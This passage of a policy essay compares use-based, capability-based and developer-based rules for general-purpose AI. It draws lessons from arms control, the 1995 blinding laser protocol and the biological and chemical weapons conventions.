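Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor target for regulation because its uses have so little in common. The same model can write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable material, and draft legal documents, where it might invent a precedent or expose a client's secrets. Rules for the model itself can't address these use-specific risks, so they have to rely on technical properties such as size and training compute, which makes them "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

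Use-based rules also leave legitimate uses alone. Anderljung and Hazell call the underlying problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to estimate it. In simplified form, the drafter divides the harm that a measure prevents by the value that it destroys:

(misuses × harm of each × share blocked) ÷ (legitimate uses × value of each × share blocked)

A measure's score is the harm it prevents divided by the benefit it blocks, and a score above 1 favours the measure. Suppose a model receives one malicious request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and the malicious request does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. A filter that blocks 80 per cent of malicious requests and 4 per cent of legitimate ones scores 80 ÷ 40, or 2. A ban on the capability blocks every request and scores 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. If the malicious request does 100,000 times as much harm, the ban scores 100.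 For catastrophes, nobody knows the frequency or the size of the harm, so the formula cannot settle the argument, but it shows which estimates the two sides disagree about.

Technical proxies also go out of date. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a Californian bill that year. A compute threshold can also cover harmless models, such as a large climate model.

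Companies may design around a technical definition. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods also produce commercially useful traits and may pose comparable or greater risks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that legislators cannot foresee what people will do with increasingly capable models. This is a serious problem for a rule that lists specific applications, but a rule can instead name a purpose or a consequence and leave the means open, so that its drafters have to foresee only the harm. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any toxic chemical intended for non-peaceful purposes and so still applies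 as chemists invent new ones.

Another objection is that use-based rules may burden far more people than necessary. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies to assess any AI system whose decisions had a "material impact" on access to jobs, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. But this problem comes mainly from the bill's broad definition of a decision and its paperwork duties. A short prohibition on a well-defined use would not burden other users in this way.

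The hardest objection to answer is that enforcing rules on use usually has to wait until someone has misused a system. Criminal law mostly works this way too and can punish failed attempts, but this offers little protection if the harm is a pandemic. Wang and colleagues therefore accept rules based on technical properties when three conditions hold: rules on use are impractical for the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. They think catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI, including bioweapons and loss of control, might justify such rules.

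### The case for regulating capabilities

A single decision by a developer can affect every later use of a model. Schwab and colleagues observe that a model's ability to generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, but people may produce the images anywhere the model is available. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. Supervising them is easier than supervising more than a billion users. A regulator can also act before release, and can require the provider to look for defects that no customer would find.

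The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, makes this case against proposals from companies such as NVIDIA and IBM to leave airline AI to airline regulators and medical AI to medical regulators. It argues that dividing regulation by industry made sense when each system did one job, but does not address misuse across many fields or systems that evade control.

Critics reply that the number of developers will not stay small. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A fixed limit would eventually apply to small firms and perhaps to individuals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the term "enforcement breaking point" for the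 level of compute at which a policy stops being effective because too many actors can violate it.

Regulators could keep raising the limit so that it always covers the leading models. Bernardi and colleagues think such a relative limit may remain more feasible, but it would stop covering older models whose dangerous capabilities have not changed. A capability-based rule that only delays the spread of a capability can still be worthwhile, provided that society uses the delay to prepare, for example by strengthening the defences of power companies.

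Wang and colleagues argue that testing a model alone cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because these depend on the people and organisations using it. Their argument is convincing for discrimination in hiring, where the same model may be fair in one company's software and unfair in another's. It is less convincing for breaking into computer networks. In a test by the AI Security Institute, two models took over a simulated company network that had no active defenders. The test does not show whether they would succeed against a well-defended network, but a regulator would still have good reason to act on such a result before release.

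Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if discovering a dangerous capability triggers expensive duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Drafters can avoid this by requiring every developer above some other threshold to have its systems tested, and by letting outsiders run the tests. Regulators would still depend on developers for much of their information, because developers know their own systems best.

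### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, entity-based regulation, which applies rules to a company because of its own characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI. They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug that has left the factory usually does not become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later.

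This approach covers risks that rules on models or their uses can miss. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm from a developer, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might combine a capable agent that has little knowledge of pathogens with a weaker model that has a lot. The approach also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, since the developer can report regularly on everything it is training or running.

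A company could try to evade the rules by spreading its spending over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the spending limit. They argue that frontier developers would still need supervision if this happened, but say they have no very good answer for the remaining risks.

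Entity-based regulation has no exact international equivalent, because treaties generally bind states. Baker notes that a treaty could impose obligations directly on corporations, but this is less common, and states would probably still have to enforce them. The nearest equivalent is Baker's suggestion of international rules for assessing whether a state's jurisdiction meets agreed standards of safety and oversight, without assessing each AI system or training run. Each party would license and supervise the large developers on its territory, and an international body would check the quality of that supervision.

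A spending trigger would need to change for a treaty. A government laboratory or military programme may publish no accounts, so the treaty would have to cover state developers explicitly. A billion dollars also buys different amounts of research in different countries, and subsidised electricity or chips would make spending look lower than it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which a developer comes under supervision once it has trained a single model above a compute threshold. They see this as second best for a national law because the threshold would become outdated, but it may be the better choice for a treaty, since governments could compare compute use across borders more easily than budgets.

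### Which rules governments could keep

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre studied why past arms control succeeded or failed. Governments must want control, which depends on whether a weapon's horror outweighs its military value. Control must also be feasible, which means that the rule is clear and that states can comply with it and verify that others do. It is more feasible when fewer states are needed for an agreement.

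Use-based rules do better on desirability because a drafter can pick out a use that armies hardly value. Bullets that leave glass fragments in the body cause great suffering and give an army no special advantage, so it gives up little by accepting a ban. A limit on the capabilities of general-purpose models would require a government to give up military, scientific and commercial benefits together. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have widely rejected chemical weapons but have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible and also far more valuable. Governments might accept a capability limit if they came to see the capability as a danger to themselves. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a treaty capping training compute and assumes that the parties fear AI about as much as states feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

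A rule's clarity depends more on its wording than on whether it regulates uses or capabilities. Complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. "No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons" and "no training above 10^26 FLOP" are both simple, while a rule requiring "appropriate" human control is not.

States also find it hard to keep rules that they can break by accident. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing cities, until German aircraft went off course and hit central London in August 1940. A government cannot guarantee that every soldier or company will respect a rule on use. A developer can stay below a compute threshold, but it cannot always predict which capabilities a training run will produce. A limit on training compute is therefore easier to obey than a ban on creating a particular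 capability.

Rules on uses and rules on capabilities are both difficult to verify. Software can change after an inspection, and outsiders cannot observe whether AI plays a part in nuclear command, although they can observe how an autonomous ship behaves near other vessels. Lamberth and Scharre consider computing power a promising point of control, especially at the training stage, because chips are physical objects. But international proposals to limit compute depend on monitoring technology that does not yet meet the standard governments would need, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

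Capability-based rules need fewer states for now, but that advantage will shrink as training becomes cheaper.

Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that states keep agreements mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind, and that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. That fear could support a rule on battlefield uses if each side can see what the other does. It offers much less protection to people whose own government uses AI against them, because a foreign government gains nothing by abusing its own citizens in return.

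### Two arguments that go too far

The difficulty of defining autonomy in the weapons talks is a weak argument for regulating uses of general-purpose models, because uses need definitions too. Some of the most difficult wording in the talks concerned human conduct, such as how specifically a commander has to choose a group of targets, and the Texas bill had the same trouble with the word "decision". The definition of autonomy was probably not the main cause of the delay in the talks. Even a well-defined use-based rule does nothing about loss of control during development. The talks do suggest replacing abstract terms with something observable wherever possible.

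Existing rules give little support to the opposite argument, that rules must limit a general-purpose model's capabilities because nobody can police its uses. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found 127 prohibitions. Of these, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. About half of the prohibitions on uses also name a way of detecting violations, compared with two fifths of those on capabilities.

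These figures describe what the texts contain, but Schwab and colleagues did not measure whether anyone enforces them. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. The jurisdictions may concentrate on uses because they have no frontier developers of their own to regulate. Still, some uses can be policed, since police and courts already deal with fraud and computer intrusion, whatever software the offender used. A limit on frontier models would also not have stopped MegaSyn from running on a laptop.

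The argument for limiting a capability is sound when only a few organisations can produce it and enforcement against its use would come too late to prevent irreversible harm. The number of organisations able to produce it may grow, however. Once many can, a limit protects much less, and drafters have to rely more on controlling materials, strengthening defences and punishing misuse.

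## Banning one capability in advance: the blinding laser protocol

Supporters of early limits often cite the CCW's fourth protocol, which bans lasers designed to blind people. Governments adopted it in 1995, when such weapons were close to production but no army had fielded them in significant numbers. The ICRC (2026) cited it as evidence that preventive rules work and called for the same approach to autonomous weapons. The protocol is a weaker precedent for capability-based rules than it seems, because it covers only lasers designed to blind, and many other military lasers can blind too.

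### Two decades of proposals

*Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested governments objected. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls from her work as an ICRC lawyer that most other governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

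The US Army's lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers with a laser was lawful. Their opinion (ICRC, *United States, Memorandum of Law*, 1988) started from the rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Shell fragments and bullets also blind people, and often kill them, so the lawyers considered a laser more humane. They also thought a ban would be anomalous, because a laser aimed at a tank could lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, but nobody could lawfully aim the same laser at a soldier walking ten metres away. Burrus Carnahan, a retired US Air Force lawyer, still defended the lawfulness of these weapons after the protocol was adopted. In *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons* (1996), he argues that whether suffering is "unnecessary" depends on the military advantage a weapon brings, however severe the injury.

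The ICRC held four expert meetings on blinding lasers between 1989 and 1991. Participants studied the technology and the eye injuries it would cause, then compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding people with lasers, but most favoured a specific rule and suggested adding a protocol to the CCW.

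In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly to strengthen its rules on landmines. Sweden pressed other governments to leave room for a new protocol on blinding lasers. By the final preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported one, and only the United States opposed it. The American delegate said the difficulties the protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit.

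Two products then made the subject urgent. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), a rifle-mounted device for attacking optical equipment. According to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, the LCMS could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet. The organisation had already exposed ten American laser programmes that May. In July, 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to change its policy.

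On 31 August the Army approved a contract for 50 LCMS prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban. A senior Pentagon official told Arkin that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

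The review conference opened in Vienna three weeks later. Its talks on landmines broke down, but it adopted the laser protocol by consensus on 13 October 1995. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998, after 20 ratifications, as Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) records. It had 111 parties in March 2025, including the United States, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*.

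### What the four articles require

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether as "their sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions". France had understood "specifically" to mean exclusively, and Britain preferred "primarily", either of which might have exempted a weapon with a second purpose. The US delegation said "specifically" also covered weapons for which blinding was only one function, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to put that meaning in the text.

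The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids parties to transfer the weapons to anyone. Austria suggested this ban because it worried that a party might supply a state outside the treaty, which could then use the weapons.

Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that this would require verification measures and that the conference had no time to negotiate them. A party may therefore develop, build and stockpile blinding lasers, provided it doesn't use or transfer them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the protocol also lacks inspections, sanctions and any duty to disclose stocks.

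Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including by training their forces. The January draft was much stronger and prohibited anyone from using laser beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare. This use-based rule would have applied to a soldier who deliberately blinded someone with a rangefinder. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded people by accident would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that negotiators should worry about the victims of blinding, not potential war criminals. The compromise places the duty on the state. Doswald-Beck reads it as still forbidding commanders to order soldiers to blind people with lasers, but a duty to take precautions is easier to dispute than a prohibition.

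Article 3 exempts blinding that is "incidental or collateral" to legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. This exemption is hard to apply to binoculars and gun sights, because a laser aimed at them leaves the lenses intact and the lenses concentrate the beam on the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blindness is the direct result of the attack and so not incidental. Arkin concludes that the text protects only the naked eye. Doswald-Beck has the better reading of Article 3, but Article 1 covers only unenhanced vision, so her argument does not extend the ban to a laser designed only to attack people using optics.

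Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, and adds a measurement of vision below 20/200 on the Snellen scale. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale suited cataracts, which blur vision, but not lasers, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number to establish whether someone had violated the protocol, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. Compute thresholds appeal to AI negotiators for similar reasons.

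### Why rangefinders stayed lawful

Under Article 1, a weapon's legal status depends on what it was designed to do, so lasers with much the same effect on the eye can differ in status.

| Laser | Purpose its maker gave | Can it blind? | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norinco's Laser Disturber | Injuring or dazzling eyes, and damaging sensors | Yes | Use and transfer probably unlawful |
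| LCMS | Finding and disabling optical equipment | Yes, from about a kilometre | Disputed |
| Rangefinder | Measuring distance | Yes, usually by accident | Lawful, with precautions |
| Dazzler | Impairing sight temporarily | Yes, at close range | Lawful, with precautions |

A test based on capability would have banned far more. The Pentagon told Congress that "virtually all laser systems" could impair vision in some conditions. Even Human Rights Watch, which wanted a stricter protocol, did not want to ban rangefinders or target designators, because they help armies hit military targets accurately. It conceded that the technical specifications of these devices might differ little from those of laser weapons, and proposed distinguishing them by "function, mission, and intent".

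The drawback of a design-purpose test is that a weapon's maker has a good deal of control over its stated purpose. In 1994 an Army legal memorandum argued that a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its main effect was to disrupt optical devices and its effect on people was "ancillary". The protocol's phrase "one of their combat functions" makes this defence harder, but a manufacturer can still describe blinding as a side effect. In 2026 the experts on autonomous weapons declined to adopt such a test.

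### The record since 1995

The Pentagon announced on 12 October 1995 that it was cancelling the LCMS, one day before the conference adopted the protocol. Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its laser from the market. Doswald-Beck observed that governments were following the protocol's general intent, since its wording seemed to leave room for weapons like the LCMS. The American decision is therefore evidence of political restraint more than of the text's strength.

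In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* stated that nobody had produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict, and suggested that stigma had restrained even states outside the protocol. The claim about use may be too strong. A 1995 Human Rights Watch report quoted a US military intelligence assessment that it was "highly probable" that laser eye injuries had occurred in the Iran–Iraq war, and British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s. Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that no state has built such weapons, since the protocol allows production and provides no inspections.

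Other military lasers have spread. *Magic Bullet?* (Chapple) reports that some armed forces have deployed lasers against drones. In February 2026 the US military used a laser to bring down a drone belonging to its own country's border agency, according to lawmakers cited in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). Article 1 does not cover a laser designed only to destroy drones, even if it could also blind people. Systems with several purposes are harder to classify. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) examines a Chinese laser that it describes as dual-use.

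Dazzlers fall outside Article 1 because their makers intend only a temporary effect. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can blind permanently at a shorter one. US forces took experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, and their commander prohibited using them to dazzle people.

In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of blinding the crew of one of its vessels with a laser, as Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023) reports. A breach of Article 1 would be hard to establish, because the Philippines would have to show that the laser was designed to blind permanently. The incident also happened outside an armed conflict. Austria had proposed applying the protocol in peacetime too, but the negotiators agreed to cover only international and internal armed conflicts.

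### What made an early ban possible

Blindness is a single effect that anyone can recognise, so delegates could agree on what they wanted to prevent even while they argued about how to measure it.

Blinding lasers also had little military value. Human Rights Watch interviewed people involved in the American programmes and concluded that the weapons would add little on a battlefield that already had long-range precision weapons. Parts of the Army evidently disagreed, since the LCMS was part of a $275 million plan to buy about 2,500 units. But the Pentagon's leaders abandoned it within weeks of awarding the contract.

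Armies also had substitutes. They kept their guns and missiles, and the protocol still allowed lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons. Mines Action Canada thinks this narrow scope allowed many major military powers to accept the ban.

Public revulsion helped overcome governments' indifference. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined its campaign. Fear that the weapons would spread gave governments a more self-interested reason to support a ban. Participants in the ICRC's meetings expected rich countries to keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most. The ICRC predicted that a mass-produced blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, although the Army expected to pay at least $85,000 for each LCMS.

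Finally, no country had fielded the weapons in significant numbers, so few armed forces had anything to give up. But Sweden's proposals failed for two decades while the danger seemed imaginary, then succeeded within months of Norinco's appearance at the arms fair. An early ban seems to need a weapon that is close enough to use for governments to take it seriously, but that their armed forces don't yet depend on.

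### Is it a precedent for autonomous weapons?

Human Rights Watch sees the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons. Its case begins with the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of armed conflict under which "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. It argues that both weapons conflict with this principle, endanger civilians and could spread to abusive governments and armed groups. In both cases governments disagreed about what existing law required, so a specific treaty would settle the matter. It also points out that the laser ban did not hold back useful technology, since armies still guide weapons with lasers and surgeons use them to correct eyesight.

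The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) compares the laser protocol with the CCW's rules on landmines, which took longer and were harder to agree on because armies already relied on the weapons. It also cites the disputes over "primarily designed" in the protocol on incendiary weapons. It recommends rules based on what autonomous systems may do, and treats the laser protocol as a model for acting early. But the laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" also makes the ban depend on a weapon's intended purpose. That wording has caused less trouble partly because the ban covers weapons for which blinding is only a secondary function, and probably also because few armed forces wanted the weapons.

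The strongest evidence that the protocol is unrepresentative comes from Human Rights Watch. It acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a broad class rather than a single type of weapon like blinding lasers, and that they could revolutionise warfare in a way blinding lasers would not have. Human Rights Watch concludes that this makes a ban more urgent. It may, but greater military value also makes a ban harder to obtain.

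Two other conditions are also weaker for autonomous weapons, because some countries already use them and a missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a program chose its target. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is closer to the laser protocol, because it would prohibit one objectionable function and let armies keep other autonomous weapons.

### Two models that can design pathogens

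Suppose a laboratory trains an AI model specifically to design viruses that are more lethal to humans. Another developer trains a general-purpose model for ordinary commercial use, and tests show that it can design the same viruses equally well. The conditions for an early ban would apply very differently to the two models.

| Condition | Model built to design pathogens | General-purpose model that can also do so |
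|---|---|---|
| One recognisable effect | Yes, a more dangerous pathogen | No, one ability among thousands |
| Low military value | Probably, for governments that have renounced biological weapons | No, the same model has many military uses |
| Substitutes | Research tools that do not make pathogens deadlier | Only if developers can remove the ability and keep the rest |
| Public revulsion | Likely to be strong | Directed at the misuse more than the model |
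| Not yet widely fielded | Possible, if governments act early | Unlikely, if the ability appears in a product already in use |

A rule modelled on Article 1 might forbid the use and transfer of AI models *specifically designed, wholly or partly, to make pathogens more lethal to humans*. Such a rule would cover the first model. The laboratory could claim to be studying vaccines, much as the Army called the LCMS an anti-optical device, but its training data and internal records might show otherwise.

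The same rule would not cover the general-purpose model, however good it was at designing viruses. Adding "wholly or partly" does not help, because the developer never set out to give the model this function. The test results show that the developer knew about the ability, not that it designed the model to have it. A rule covering any model that its provider knows can design such pathogens would be a capability-based rule rather than a design-purpose test.

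A user might then fine-tune the general-purpose model on data about dangerous viruses. The ban would cover the altered copy, because the user had designed it for that purpose. But the developer could still lawfully supply the original to anyone who wanted to alter it in the same way.

Copying the rest of the protocol would create further problems. An exemption like Article 3, for dangerous abilities that arise incidentally from legitimate work, would fit general-purpose models almost perfectly. The protocol also doesn't ban production, and that omission would matter more for models than it did for lasers. A stored blinding laser harms nobody until someone takes it into battle, but a thief could copy a stored model's weights while leaving the original in place.

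Article 2 is a better starting point for general-purpose models, because its duty to take precautions applies to every laser system, whatever its maker designed it for. An equivalent rule could require governments to ensure that developers take all feasible precautions to prevent their models from helping anyone create dangerous pathogens. Developers might have to leave certain data out of training, test models before release and block dangerous requests. Governments would still argue about what was feasible, but a developer could not escape the duty by showing that it built the model for another purpose.

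## Banning by purpose: the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 make the status of a material depend mainly on what its holder wants it for. Lawyers call this technique the general-purpose criterion. A design-purpose test like the one for blinding lasers would not have suited these treaties, because they had to cover materials that nobody designed. Anthrax bacteria live in soil, and vaccine makers grow them. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. The criterion relies on physical evidence that general-purpose AI models mostly don't provide, although it otherwise looks well suited to them.

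### The wording of the two bans

Article I of the BWC, as quoted by the National Academies, commits each party "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including preventing disease and protecting people from attack. The same commitment covers equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

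Article I of the CWC bans chemical weapons, according to the text from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty. Article II defines them as "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the treaty. Precursors are the ingredients of a toxic chemical. The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control.

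The two tests differ slightly. A laboratory that holds far more plague bacteria than its vaccine research needs has no "justification" for them, even if its staff mean no harm. "Intended" refers to a state of mind, which is harder to prove, so the condition on types and quantities limits which purposes a holder can plausibly claim.

For hardware, both treaties use a weaker test, based on what an item was designed for. Switzerland joined the BWC on the condition that it could decide for itself which equipment the test covers. The United States objected, arguing that the ban covers items whose design shows that they could have no other use, or that they were meant to be capable of the prohibited use. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that few items would meet these criteria.

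### How the criterion works

The CWC first defines toxic chemicals by what they can do. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Chlorine, rat poison and many medicines qualify.

All of these chemicals are chemical weapons by default, but the exception for permitted purposes excludes almost all of them. A water company's chlorine is lawful because the company intends to purify water with it, and the treaty does not require the company to get permission to hold it.

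Type and quantity help show whether the stated purpose is true. A water company could not justify holding sarin, a nerve agent, because sarin does not purify water. A company that held a hundred times more chlorine than its customers could use would also have to explain why.

The same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an air force loads it onto a helicopter to drop on a town, even though it appears on none of the treaty's lists. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that Syria's air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people.

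### Nitrogen mustard in a cancer institute

Nitrogen mustard blisters the skin and lungs, but doctors have used it against cancer since the 1940s. It is on Schedule 1, the strictest of the CWC's three lists. Part VI of the treaty's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, allows a party to hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The party may never hold more than 1 tonne in total, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year.

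Suppose a cancer institute wants to make nitrogen mustard for research.

| Amount | What follows under the treaty |
|---|---|
| The institute makes 50 grams a year | No declaration or inspection |
| The institute makes 2 kilograms a year | The government approves the laboratory, describes it to the OPCW 180 days before work begins, declares its production every year and admits inspectors |
| The institute wants 12 kilograms a year | Too much for the institute; the country's "single small-scale facility" has to make it, in vessels of no more than 100 litres |
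| The country holds 800 kilograms | Below the limit, but lawful only if the country can justify that much for permitted purposes |
| The country holds 1.2 tonnes | A breach, whatever the purpose |

The tonne is a fixed limit, but an amount below it is still evidence of purpose. If the country's patients and researchers need 3 kilograms a year, a stock of 800 kilograms is unlawful although it is below the limit. Even the 50 grams would be a chemical weapon if a staff member made them to poison someone.

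These numbers are useful because an army needs far more of a chemical than a laboratory does. Parties to the CWC declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had destroyed all of them by July 2023. Quantity is much poorer evidence against an assassin, who needs only a tiny amount.

### Why the chemical convention also has lists

The criterion determines what is unlawful, but inspectors could not use it to choose which sites to visit, because much of the chemical industry handles toxic substances. The schedules therefore list the chemicals that parties must declare and inspectors may check, but they do not limit the ban.

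The duties vary with the risk, according to UK government guidance (2016). Schedule 1 chemicals have a history as weapons and little or no other use, so any declared production facility is subject to inspection. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial use, and inspections begin above a set amount, 10 kilograms a year for the most dangerous. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk.

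A fixed list goes out of date. The Soviet Union developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks before the CWC took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Published accounts had described them for years, but the schedules stayed the same from April 1997 to June 2020, according to Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022). In March 2018, somebody used a Novichok against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. A second incident with the same chemical killed a woman that summer. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, which Russia denied.

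The poisoning was already a breach of the CWC, because killing a former spy is not a permitted purpose. Adding the agents to the treaty's schedules also required states to declare them and admit inspectors. Under Article XV, any party can propose a technical change to the schedules, and no parliament has to ratify it. The Executive Council examines the proposal and makes a recommendation, which takes effect unless a party objects within 90 days. If one does, the annual conference of the parties decides.

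The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted their proposal on 16 October 2018, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records, and Russia later submitted its own. The conference adopted both on 27 November 2019. The second decision, OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), stressed the importance of updating the schedules to address existing threats. Chemistry World counted five new families of compounds, the first additions since the treaty began. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), and the existing declaration rules for Schedule 1 then applied to the newly listed chemicals (OPCW, 2020).

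Ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok. The OPCW found that the agent resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the list. The ban still covered it, which shows the main advantage of keeping the ban separate from the list. The case also illustrates what Kelle describes as the limits of using lists to implement a general prohibition.

Kelle also doubts that the 2019 changes solved the underlying problem of parties accusing each other of cheating. Inspection powers help only if governments are willing to use them, and Britain took the Salisbury case to the Executive Council without invoking the treaty's formal procedure for clarifying suspicions.

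### The biological convention without inspectors

The BWC has 189 parties and was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The treaty has no schedules and no inspectors. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

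The Soviet Union helped to write the BWC and then violated it. From the 1970s an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, who developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons alongside medical work. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant, and Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it. The programme plainly violated Article I, so better wording would not have stopped it.

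In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a verification protocol. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its biological defence programme and its companies. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, reports that some specialists now think true verification may be impossible, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon and an observer cannot immediately tell which it is making. Quantity is also weaker evidence in biology than in chemistry, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial.

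In September 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel found no sign of further action by December. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that such a system could help the parties compare information but could not create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

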